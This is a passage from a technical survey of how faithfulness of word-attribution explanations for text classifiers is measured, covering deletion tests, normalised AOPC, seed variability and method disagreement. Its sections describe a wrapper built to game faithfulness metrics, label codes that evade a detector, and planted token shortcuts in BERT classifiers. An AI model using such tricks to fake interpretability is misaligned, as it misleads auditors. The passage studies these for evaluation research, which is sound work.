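Explanation scores usually got worse when the classifier was trained on masked text. One test tried many random rationales and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of these rationales fell from .56 with standard training to .32 with masked training. On SNLI, their sufficiency, for which lower is better, rose from −.02 to .15. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find fragments that push confidence towards 0 or 1 when the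 classifier has never trained on fragments. Input reduction relies on the same weakness. Good scores on an ordinary classifier may therefore be partly due to the damage that removing words does to the text.

The method of removal also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by removing random tokens from the inputs of classifiers with standard training and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask symbol or stopped the network from attending to them. Averaging over plausible replacement words often left accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method did, which is surprising because it produces the most natural texts. But accuracy may be a poor guide here. If a language model fills the gap in "The film was ___" with "good" when the original word was "bad", the new sentence is still natural, but the classifier's prediction will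 no longer match the original label.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) takes masked training further. Half of each batch is left intact, and a random share of each text in the other half is masked, from none of it to all of it. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on unmasked texts. One check of whether the training worked is to mask every token. A classifier should then do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common label. RoBERTa classifiers did worse than that after ordinary training but matched it after masked training. A second check is a statistical test that compares the network's internal states on different texts to detect inputs unlike those it was trained on. Masked texts passed this test consistently only after masked training, though passing doesn't prove that there is no problem.

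Madsen and colleagues mask the words that an attribution method ranks highest in steps, recalculating the attributions each time, and compare the classifier's performance with its performance under random masking. A method's score is the area between the two performance curves, in percent, so a method no better than chance scores 0. On sentences from film reviews, occlusion scored 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8 and gradient × input −3.7.

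Occlusion has two advantages in this test. First, it scores words by masking them, which is also how the test works. Second, its scores have signs, so the test can start by masking the words that support the label and may push the classifier to the opposite label. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs, occlusion fell to 16.6 and integrated gradients to 13.7. They leave readers to decide whether comparing signed and unsigned scores is fair.

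Masked training can't help someone who has to audit an existing classifier, because it produces a different one. Hooker and colleagues had earlier proposed deleting the top-scoring words from the whole dataset and retraining, which has the same drawback. Madsen and colleagues propose deploying the classifier trained with masking, so that the classifier people test is the one they use. This seems reasonable for a new system, since it only makes training longer.

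### Two classifiers, two scales

A perfect explanation can still get a mediocre score. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this for a version of the deletion test that removes tokens one at a time, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and averages the drop over all *T* steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } i \text{ tokens})\big]$$

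AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose two classifiers each add up fixed contributions from four words. The words contribute .4, .3, .2 and .1 in the first classifier, and .7, .2, .1 and 0 in the second. These contributions are the correct attribution scores because the words don't interact. Deleting the words one by one in that order lowers the first classifier's output by .4, .7, .9 and 1, for an average drop (AOPC) of .75, and the second's by .7, .9, 1 and 1, for an AOPC of .90. The second explanation looks more faithful only because the second classifier relies on fewer words.

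Interactions make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier adds .7 if two particular words are both present and .3 if two others are. Its AOPC is between .65 and .925, depending on the order in which the words are removed. For a classifier that needs only one word from each pair, the range is .325 to .60. The worst possible explanation of the first classifier therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of the second.

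Edin and colleagues found such differences in real networks too. On the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged .3 for one classifier and .8 for another. A score of .25 would be close to perfect for one and poor for the other. They propose to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce for that text and classifier:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

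Both adding classifiers then score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, and 12 words can be ordered in about 479 million ways. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few.

Normalising the scores changed which classifiers appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues count eleven studies at leading venues that compared unnormalised scores across classifiers. For one text and one classifier, normalising can't change which of two attribution methods does better, because it applies the same subtraction and division to both scores, but it can change the methods' averages over many texts.

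*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods*, by Hase and colleagues, is one of the eleven studies, and its comparison of standard and masked training involves two different classifiers. Its supplement allows a rough normalisation, because it checks every possible rationale for short film-review sentences and so finds the best achievable score. LIME's comprehensiveness was .524 with standard training and .458 with masked training, but the best achievable score also fell, from .563 to .493, so LIME reached 93% of it both times.

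Carton and colleagues use a reference point that takes less computation, the classifier's output for an empty text. If the full comment scores .90 and an empty text scores .10, the difference is .80, and a rationale with a sufficiency of .05 preserves 94% of it. But if the classifier leans towards "did not help" and gives an empty text .80, the difference is only .10, and the same rationale preserves half of it.

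### A wrapper that raises both scores

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues show how it applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They put a wrapper around an existing classifier, with a second network that recognises what kind of text has come in:

1. If the text is complete, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier.
2. If the text is only the rationale for a label, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 1.
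3. If the text is missing the rationale for a label, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 0.

For the comment about the syrup, comprehensiveness would rise from .60 to .90 and sufficiency would improve from .05 to −.10. The labels and highlights for complete texts stay the same. The trick works because a text with only the highlighted words, or with those words removed, is easy to tell from a complete text.

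On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from .18 to .89. It raised that of random highlights from .01 to .65, well above LIME's .38 without the wrapper. (The paper prints the same figures for random highlights on BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error.) Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals *f(r)* − *f(x* without *r)*, which can't exceed 1. The wrapper raised this difference from .16 to 1.00 for LIME on BoolQ.

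Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, so this doesn't invalidate comparisons of several attribution methods on one ordinary classifier. The risk is greater when a developer cites high scores as proof that a classifier is easy to explain, particularly if training rewarded those scores. The classifier could then have learned to treat fragments differently, and neither measure would reveal it. Hsia and colleagues also report that two simple ways of encoding the label in the choice of words get the best possible scores from EVAL-X, the separate predictor that Jethani and colleagues built to detect such codes.

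### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan used soft deletion to try to reduce the damage to the text. Their test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and blanks out the rest. It then measures how much the model's predictions change. Because the test uses the scores directly, it needs no cut-off between highlighted and other words.

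*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in this test. Suppose two methods rank four words in the same order, one with scores of .9, .8, .7 and .6 and the other with .4, .3, .2 and .1. The test keeps an average of three words for the first method and one for the second. The first method will probably get a better sufficiency score just because the model receives more words.

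Huang and Chan tested language models, and for classification they looked at the probability of the label word, such as "Negative". On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also got the better result for sufficiency, .132 against .089. (Higher is better in this version.)

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power *α*, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text:

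$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is a token's score and *π* is the share to keep. Scores of .81, .25, .09 and .01 average .29. If *π* is .45, the exponent *α* is ½, because the square roots of the scores (.9, .5, .3 and .1) average .45. The words keep the same ranking by score. The full test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and combines the results.

With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models in the main comparison. The comprehensiveness results are harder to trust because, averaged over five datasets, random scores beat three of the eight attribution methods for one model and two for the other. On film-review sentences, random scores beat all eight methods for one of the models.

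Huang and Chan also introduce their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which has the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, this lead depends on BoolQ, where scores are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average .55, slightly less than the .57 for plain attention weights. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with blanked-out tokens may still differ from natural ones, so the correction makes the comparison fairer but does not solve the off-distribution problem.

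### What people marked is not what the classifier used

Many studies compare highlights with human rationales, the parts of a text that people marked to explain why its label is right. Close agreement shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful, because the people who marked the text had no knowledge of the classifier.

People would probably mark "did not cure my ailments" in the comment about the syrup. An attribution method that wrongly returns those words for classifier B gets a perfect score for agreement with people, while one that correctly returns "The ." gets zero.

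Human rationales themselves often do badly on deletion tests. Carton and colleagues applied both measures to human rationales from six datasets and found cases like these, with sufficiency converted to the definition used for the syrup example:

| Text | What people marked | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an album's release year, with an encyclopedia passage | Evidence that lacks the album's title | .995 | .224 |
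| A comment with two personal attacks | One of the attacks | 0 | .001 |
| "A man sits on a couch…" and "The man is laying down on the couch" | "sits" and "laying" | .998 | .999 |
| A polite comment, labelled as no attack | Nothing | .029 | 0 |

In the first two cases, people left out something relevant. In the third, "sits" and "laying" are enough for a person to see the contradiction but weren't enough for the classifier. In the fourth, the classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient. Normalising by the empty text corrects this and shows that rationales for "no attack" are barely more informative than no text at all.

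Carton and colleagues also found that human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate classifier, than for much simpler models, logistic regression and random forests, on five of the six datasets. RoBERTa may have learned to use evidence that people didn't mark. But they deleted the words outside the rationales and mostly tested classifiers that hadn't been trained on fragments, so some of the loss may come from the damage to the text.

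Human rationales are a useful yardstick for deciding whether a classifier relies on appropriate evidence, once there is independent reason to trust the explanation.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create classifiers for which the right answer is known. They work with three datasets: short sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. For each, they proceed as follows:

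1. Invent tokens that don't occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", and a rule that links them to the label.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Run the attribution methods on the first classifier and check whether the shortcut tokens come out on top.

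Bastings and colleagues use three rules. In the first, one token decides the label. In the second, "#0" or "#1" decides it only if a third token is also present. In the third, the order in which "#0" and "#1" appear decides it. For the two-token rules, they put single shortcut tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier can't rely on one token alone. Real classifiers learn similar rules. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT largely ignores the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

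Step 4 verifies that the classifier uses the shortcut. The classifiers with planted shortcuts labeled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, while those without got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in these texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on the original test texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the classifiers had learned the ordinary task too.

The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's *k* tokens that appear among the method's top *k*. If the shortcut is "#0" and "#1" and the two highest-scoring tokens are "#0" and "cure", precision is 0.5. The table shows precision averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and rule, for BERT and for an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

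| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | .61 | .98 |
| Gradient × input | .82 | .44 |
| Integrated gradients | .88 | .65 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | .85 | .83 |

Gradient length, the simplest of these methods, scores a token by the size of its gradient, without multiplying by the input. It ranked last on the LSTM and first on BERT, where its lowest precision for any combination was .87. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged.

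An attribution method that finds one rule may miss another, even for the same type of classifier. Gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time on the LSTM, but for whole film reviews, its precision fell to .35 when the rule also required a third token.

### Settings that change the result

Small choices in the software mattered as much as the choice of method. Each token's gradient is a list of several hundred numbers, which the software must reduce to one. For a list such as 3, −3, 1 and −1, the vector length is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1² + 1², or about 4.5, but the average is 0 because the positive and negative numbers cancel. On BERT, precision was .98 with the vector length and about .42 with the average.

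The results for integrated gradients depended on the baseline. The BERT figure in the table uses the mask symbol as the baseline. With all zeros instead, average precision dropped to .44, the same as for gradient × input, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 didn't help. Results also depended on whether attributions were computed for the final probability or for the raw score that the network converts into it. For single-token shortcuts in toxic comments, precision was .69 with raw scores and about .28 with probabilities.

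With whole film reviews and the rule about order, LIME's precision on BERT rose from .44 with 100 altered copies to .70 with 1,000, but only to .71 with 3,000. LIME usually did better when the software replaced words with the unknown-word symbol than with the mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues think this is because BERT sees the unknown-word symbol, but not the mask symbol, during training on the task, which is the off-distribution problem again.

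These settings may explain some of the conflicting results in earlier work. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. For example, Hase and colleagues found that plain gradients did much worse than other methods on BERT, while Bastings and colleagues found them the best. But Hase and colleagues summed the numbers in each token's gradient, which lets positive and negative values cancel, as averaging does.

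*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), an influential early comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, scored attribution methods on several properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, for three tasks and three types of network. According to the summary in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), gradient-based methods did best across tasks and types of network. The results from planted shortcuts suggest that "gradient-based" is too broad a category to recommend, since on BERT it includes both the best and the worst methods tested. Bastings and colleagues mention that another team, following earlier work, averaged the gradients and found single-token shortcuts in only 12% to 13% of cases.

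### From planted shortcuts to ordinary decisions

A planted shortcut is unusually easy to find because one or two tokens decide the label completely, they appear nowhere else in the language, and no other words carry the same evidence. In an ordinary review, dozens of words may each contribute a little, and some of them interact. A method that misses a planted shortcut has clearly failed for that classifier, but finding one shows only that the method can detect strong, concentrated evidence of that kind.

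Madsen and colleagues argue that the results don't generalise at all. Bastings and colleagues found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so a result for a classifier with planted shortcuts can't be assumed to hold for the classifier and data someone cares about. This is a fair objection to using the table as a general ranking, but a weaker one to using the protocol as Bastings and colleagues intended, to choose a method for finding a particular kind of flaw. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on star ratings could plant a similar rule in a copy of the training data, train the same type of network, and see which method and settings find the planted rule.

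Results from the two kinds of test also partly agree. Gradient × input did badly at finding planted shortcuts on BERT, and it did worse than random in Madsen and colleagues' deletion test on film-review sentences with RoBERTa, a closely related model. Because the tests have different weaknesses, the two results together are better evidence against the method than either alone. An easier check is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the highlights change. This can expose a method that ignores what the network has learned, but it can't show that a method finds the right words.

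Agreement between attribution methods is much weaker evidence. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They scored features of the network's internal state instead of tokens, then changed those features directly to measure their real effects. The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at .42 to .80, but most of their correlations with the measured effects were too weak to rule out chance.

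Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the cause of a change in sentiment was known. They either added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word in a sentence. They then checked whether the attribution scores picked out the internal features that the edit had changed. On a measure where guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1, the scores reached .792 for additions and .520 for deletions. The test is noisy, because the model's output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. It also tested scores for internal features, and scores for tokens might behave differently.

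With planted shortcuts, as with the additions, researchers insert something and look for it. But some ordinary labels depend on what a text lacks. The polite Wikipedia comment counted as "no attack" because it contained no insult, and people marked nothing in it. An attribution method must still score every token in that comment, and the software will highlight the highest-scoring ones unless it has a minimum score for highlights.

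## Do highlights stay the same when nothing relevant has changed?

Deletion tests and planted shortcuts check whether a highlight is right. A simpler check is to produce the highlight twice and compare the results. If they differ, the explanation may be unreliable, but that depends on what changed in between:

| What changes | What stays the same | Could both highlights be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
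| The random copies of the text that LIME or Kernel SHAP draws | Classifier, text, method | No, unless words are tied |
| The random seed for training the classifier | Training data, text, method | Yes, if the two classifiers rely on different words |
| The attribution method | Classifier, text | Yes, if the methods measure different things |
| A few words of the text, but not its label | Classifier, method | Yes, if the classifier treats the new words differently |

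A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it determines things like the network's starting values and the order of the training texts.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) found in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* that small edits to a text can change its attributions considerably while the label stays the same.

### Measuring the overlap

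A common way to compare two highlights is the Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compares two classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Both correctly labelled a positive film review that begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn". The six highest-scoring tokens were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "##tly", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and "def" for the other. The lists share only "at" and "yarn" out of ten distinct tokens, an overlap of .20.

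The Jaccard overlap is lower than the share of tokens in common. Two lists of six tokens that share four have an overlap of 4/8, or .50, although two thirds of each list is the same. If each list contains a random quarter of the tokens in a long text, the overlap is about .14. The measure also ignores order, so lists with the same tokens in a different order have an overlap of 1.

### Rerunning a method on the same classifier

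LIME and Kernel SHAP sample a different set of altered copies of the text each time they run, so their scores vary slightly between runs. This can change which word is highlighted when two words have similar scores.

Suppose that, with unlimited copies, LIME would give "not" a coefficient of .10 and "cure" .08. The text has 20 distinct words, and the classifier's score typically differs from LIME's linear model by .33. With 500 copies, the earlier formula for LIME's sampling noise gives each coefficient a standard error of about .03. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, "cure" gets the higher score in about 32% of runs, so two runs disagree about the top word 43% of the time. With 3,000 copies, they still disagree about 21% of the time.

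Some software always uses the same random seed, so every run draws the same copies and produces the same highlight. This hides the noise without reducing it. It is better to run the method several times with different seeds, then either average the scores or mark the words whose ranking changes between runs.

Occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP don't draw random samples, so they give the same scores every time for the same classifier and text. This repeatability doesn't show that the scores are right, because a method that always highlighted the first word of a text would also be repeatable.

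### Two classifiers with nearly the same labels

Zafar and colleagues tested what happens to highlights when the classifier changes but its labels mostly don't. They paired each of four datasets (financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession) with each of four pre-trained transformers. For each of the 16 pairs, they added new layers to the transformer to choose the label, and trained the classifier twice from different random starting values for those layers. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts.

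They then compared the top 25% of tokens on texts where both versions chose the same label. They also compared a trained classifier with an "untrained" one, whose top layers still had random values. Two trained classifiers should agree much more than a trained and an untrained one. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the text with random noise added to the embeddings.

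| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained | Combinations where the two figures are within .10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | .68 | .69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | .67 | .64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | .56 | .50 | 7 of 16 |
| Kernel SHAP | .65 | .29 | 0 of 16 |

An overlap of .56 means the two selections share roughly 70% of their tokens. This is far more than expected by chance, but about three in ten highlighted tokens depend on the random starting values. For SmoothGrad and Kernel SHAP, some of the difference may be sampling noise, since both methods draw random samples. The other two methods don't, so their differences must come from the classifiers.

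The overlap also depended on the type of network. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had the highest overlap between trained versions for every dataset and method. With integrated gradients on whole film reviews, the overlap was .82 for DistilBERT and .36 for RoBERTa.

The first test shows that two classifiers can look interchangeable on a test set and still get different highlights. Zafar and colleagues present it as a practical version of implementation invariance and conclude that the methods fail it. However, implementation invariance applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input, and these classifiers only agreed on most labels. Integrated gradients provably has the property, so when its scores differ, the networks' outputs must also differ for some inputs. One classifier may be less confident than the other, or they may respond differently to the intermediate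 inputs between the baseline and the text.

### The untrained classifier had already learned something

The second test seems more damaging, particularly for gradient length. If a highlight looks the same before and after training, it can hardly show what the classifier learned.

However, the "untrained" classifiers kept some of their training. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the top layers and kept the transformer underneath, including any layers they had adjusted for the task. On sentences from film reviews, where the two labels are about equally common, three of the four untrained classifiers were right 21%, 22% and 30% of the time, and the fourth was right 80% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. A classifier that is right 21% of the time separates positive from negative reviews as well as one that is right 79% of the time, but with the labels swapped.

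These classifiers therefore still contained a lot of information about sentiment, so some overlap with the trained versions is expected. The swapped labels may also explain part of Kernel SHAP's low figure. A word like "great" would support "positive" in the trained classifier and "negative" in the swapped one. Gradient length has no sign, so "great" could rank high for both. But if words are ranked from the most positive SHAP score down, "great" would rank high for one classifier and low for the other whenever both chose the same label.

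Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the untrained classifiers, removing tokens in order of score until the label changed. For BERT on film-review sentences, they had to remove 26% of the tokens in Kernel SHAP's order and 49% in random order. They count this as another failure, because the methods did better than chance on an untrained classifier.

That conclusion is too harsh. A network with random top layers still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. Zafar and colleagues are right, though, to recommend measuring an untrained classifier as a baseline before relying on a deletion score. A good score can show that a method tracks what the network computes, even if the network has learned nothing useful.

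### A hundred classifiers and 42 readers

Two trained versions per combination are too few to show how widely highlights vary. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained 200 versions of CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, to tell news articles from opinion pieces, each with a different random seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They found 100 versions whose accuracies did not differ significantly, so they had no reason to prefer one over another.

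In one news text about a parliamentary motion, LRP gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks for two of the models, and to "partis" (parties), "gouvernement" (government) and "l'Union européenne" (the European Union) for a third. All three models had labelled the text correctly. A reader who saw only the third model's highlights would probably think the classifier recognised political news by its subject, but the highlights for the other two suggest that it responded to sentence structure.

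In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) compared this variation with the variation between people. They trained 100 CamemBERT models on 8,000 articles and applied them to ten short excerpts, five from news and five from opinion pieces. For each excerpt, 41 or 42 people also chose a label and highlighted the words that led them to it, using three colours to mark degrees of importance.

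People marked a few long stretches of text, while LRP spread its scores over many separate tokens. In one opinion piece, people marked judgemental verbs such as "gausser" (mock). The models gave higher scores to connectives such as "toutefois" (however) and to the first and last tokens of sentences.

### How the correlation works

To measure agreement, Bogaert and colleagues correlate each explanation with the average of all the others, then average the results. With $a_s$ for the list of scores from model *s*, $\bar a_{-s}$ for the average list from the other models, *m* for the number of models and *r* for the Pearson correlation, the measure is

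$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} r\big(a_s, \bar a_{-s}\big)$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Suppose three models give these scores to six words from the comment about the syrup:

| | not | cure | ailments | syrup | did | my |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
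| Model 1 | .9 | .8 | .7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | .7 | .9 | .8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | .8 | .7 | .9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure is .98 because all three models score the same three words high and the same three low. But if we keep only the score of each model's top word and set the others to 0, the measure falls to −.32, because each model has a different top word.

The real models showed the same pattern. For every excerpt, agreement was lower with only the top token than with all tokens, and the drop was much larger for the models than for people. As Bogaert and colleagues included more of the top tokens, the models' agreement rose, then levelled off at between .4 and .5 for opinion pieces and between .6 and .8 for news. This took around 20 tokens for opinion pieces and around 60 for news. The excerpts had 69 to 129 tokens, so for news, agreement levelled off only when about half the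 text or more was included.

Near-ties like those in the example can explain only some of the drop, because the models' agreement was well below .98 even with every token included. The measure also overstates the agreement between two individual models, because averaging cancels out each model's peculiarities. If every pair of explanations correlates at *ρ* and all have a similar spread, each explanation correlates at about √*ρ* with the average of many others. A value of .45 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about .20 between two models. This fits the 2023 study, in which the direct correlation between models' explanations was about .15 for one text and .39 for another.

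### Fewer shades, different agreement

People could choose only one of three colours or none, while LRP scores each token on a continuous scale. To compare the two, Bogaert and colleagues sorted the LRP scores into a few categories. One version divides the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal parts. The other sets the boundaries separately for each text so that each colour covers as many words as it did in the human highlights.

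In the syrup example, the first version gives .9 and .8 the strongest colour and .7 the next one, so each model now has two words tied for first place. Bogaert and colleagues treat each tied word as the top word in turn. Calculated this way, agreement on the top word rises from −.32 to .20 even though the classifiers haven't changed, while agreement on all words falls from .98 to .93 because the categories discard some information.

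On the real data, discretising also brought the models' results closer to the human ones, and the boundaries based on human highlights brought them closer still. Bogaert and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because tied scores can raise a correlation without any real increase in similarity. Discretising may still be the less misleading way to show scores when the differences between the top ones are too small to mean much, because it stops readers from treating a word scored .9 as clearly more important than one scored .8.

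For one excerpt, the highlights should differ between models because the models disagreed about the label. All 42 people called it an opinion piece, but 57 of the 100 models labelled it news. The highlights mostly did differ between the two groups of models. Those that chose "opinion" gave a high score to "raison", from the phrase "avoir raison" (to be right), and those that chose "news" gave one to "autorise" (authorises), a verb in a quotation. But the opening quotation mark and the first word, "Aujourd'hui" (today), scored high in both groups. Bogaert and colleagues suspect that these tokens scored high because they come at the start.

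The comparison with people has limits. All ten excerpts came from a set that 26 student readers had labelled unanimously, so their reasons may also have been unusually similar. The study also covers only one type of network, one task and one attribution method.

### Switching the method

Occlusion and Shapley values assigned opposite signs to "good" in "not good", so some disagreement between methods is unavoidable. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how much methods disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, all regular users of such methods, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

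Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news texts into four topics. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text, using several measures. Feature agreement is the share of top words that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only words that are also in the same position. If one method's top three words are "not", "cure" and "ailments", in that order, and another's are "cure", "ailments" and "not", feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

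Rank agreement was below .1 for most pairs of methods, but this exaggerates how much they differ, because a single word inserted at the top of a list moves every other word out of position. Feature agreement is more relevant to highlights, which usually show a set of words without numbering them. For gradients and gradient × input, one of the better-matched pairs, feature agreement was .61, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about .44. Choosing a quarter of the words at random would give a feature agreement of about .25.

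Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of altered copies for LIME and Kernel SHAP until the scores no longer changed significantly, which took about 500 copies. The remaining disagreement must come mostly from what the methods measure and from settings such as the baseline.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts criminal reoffending from seven features. About a third of the participants' reasons for trusting one explanation over the other concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, even when the less plausible one correctly shows that the model relies on a shortcut.

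*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training classifiers partly for agreement between methods. This could help if it produces a simpler classifier, for which different definitions of importance give similar answers. But Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests showed that agreement alone isn't evidence of faithfulness. Training for agreement also can't settle a disagreement about a classifier already in use.

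### Why identical scores can hide opposite behaviour

A highlight that stayed the same across reruns, seeds and methods could still mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, prove this for a group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods in this group have two properties:

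- Completeness, here with the model's average output as the reference if there are several baselines.
- Linearity, which applies when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature. Each feature's score must then be the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. Two models with one feature each show why the scores can't be used to answer them. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.2 when the feature is 0.8, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for the feature in both models. Yet increasing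 the feature slightly above 1 would raise A's output and lower B's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any score. One can fix how a model behaves near the input, then adjust its behaviour further away until the score comes out as desired. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when a contrasting behaviour is present. For any rule that uses only the feature's scores,

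$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Flipping a coin achieves .5 + .5 = 1, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the features vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the models under consideration are flexible enough to include ones like B, as ordinary neural networks are. Embeddings vary continuously, but a token that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover word deletion.

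The guarantee also has several limits. Most methods describe linear models correctly. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, because they measure the slope at the input. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so real data or ordinary training might produce models for which the scores are more informative.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this last possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but not on text. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

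They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model as often as needed to answer it. For ten continuous features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of cases where a small change matters, without false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too steeply. This is often easier with text. For example, one can find out whether a classifier would change its label without "not" by deleting the word and running the classifier once. The result may reflect the damage to the sentence, but it answers the question directly.

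### When a different highlight can be right

The best defence of attribution methods against the seed results is that equally accurate classifiers may really use different words. In the comment with "useless", "pointless" and three similar words, one training run could produce a classifier that relies mainly on "useless", and another run could produce one that relies on "pointless". Both classifiers would give the right label, but a faithful method should highlight different words for each. Carter and colleagues' results fit this, since the words that were enough for one of their networks usually weren't enough for the other.

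This defence doesn't work for reruns of LIME or Kernel SHAP. The classifier, the text and the score being estimated are the same in both runs, so if one run gives "not" a score of .12 and the other gives it .07, at least one of those estimates is wrong.

When classifiers trained with different seeds get different highlights, deleting each one's highlighted words from the input to both can help test whether the classifiers really differ. Suppose the method highlights "useless" for classifier 1 and "pointless" for classifier 2. If the highlights reflect a real difference, deleting "useless" should lower classifier 1's score more than deleting "pointless" does, and the reverse should hold for classifier 2. If both deletions have the same effect on both classifiers, the difference between the highlights probably comes from the method or from near-ties. Words that can replace each other completely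 would have to be deleted in groups.

Bogaert and colleagues accept in the 2023 study that different models can reach the same label in different ways, but they argue that one explanation is then not enough. In their example of an automated legal judgment, if the explanations from equally good models highlight very different words for the same judgment, showing the person on trial only one of them is partly arbitrary. They say one should at least check that the explanations aren't spread so evenly that any of them could have come up.

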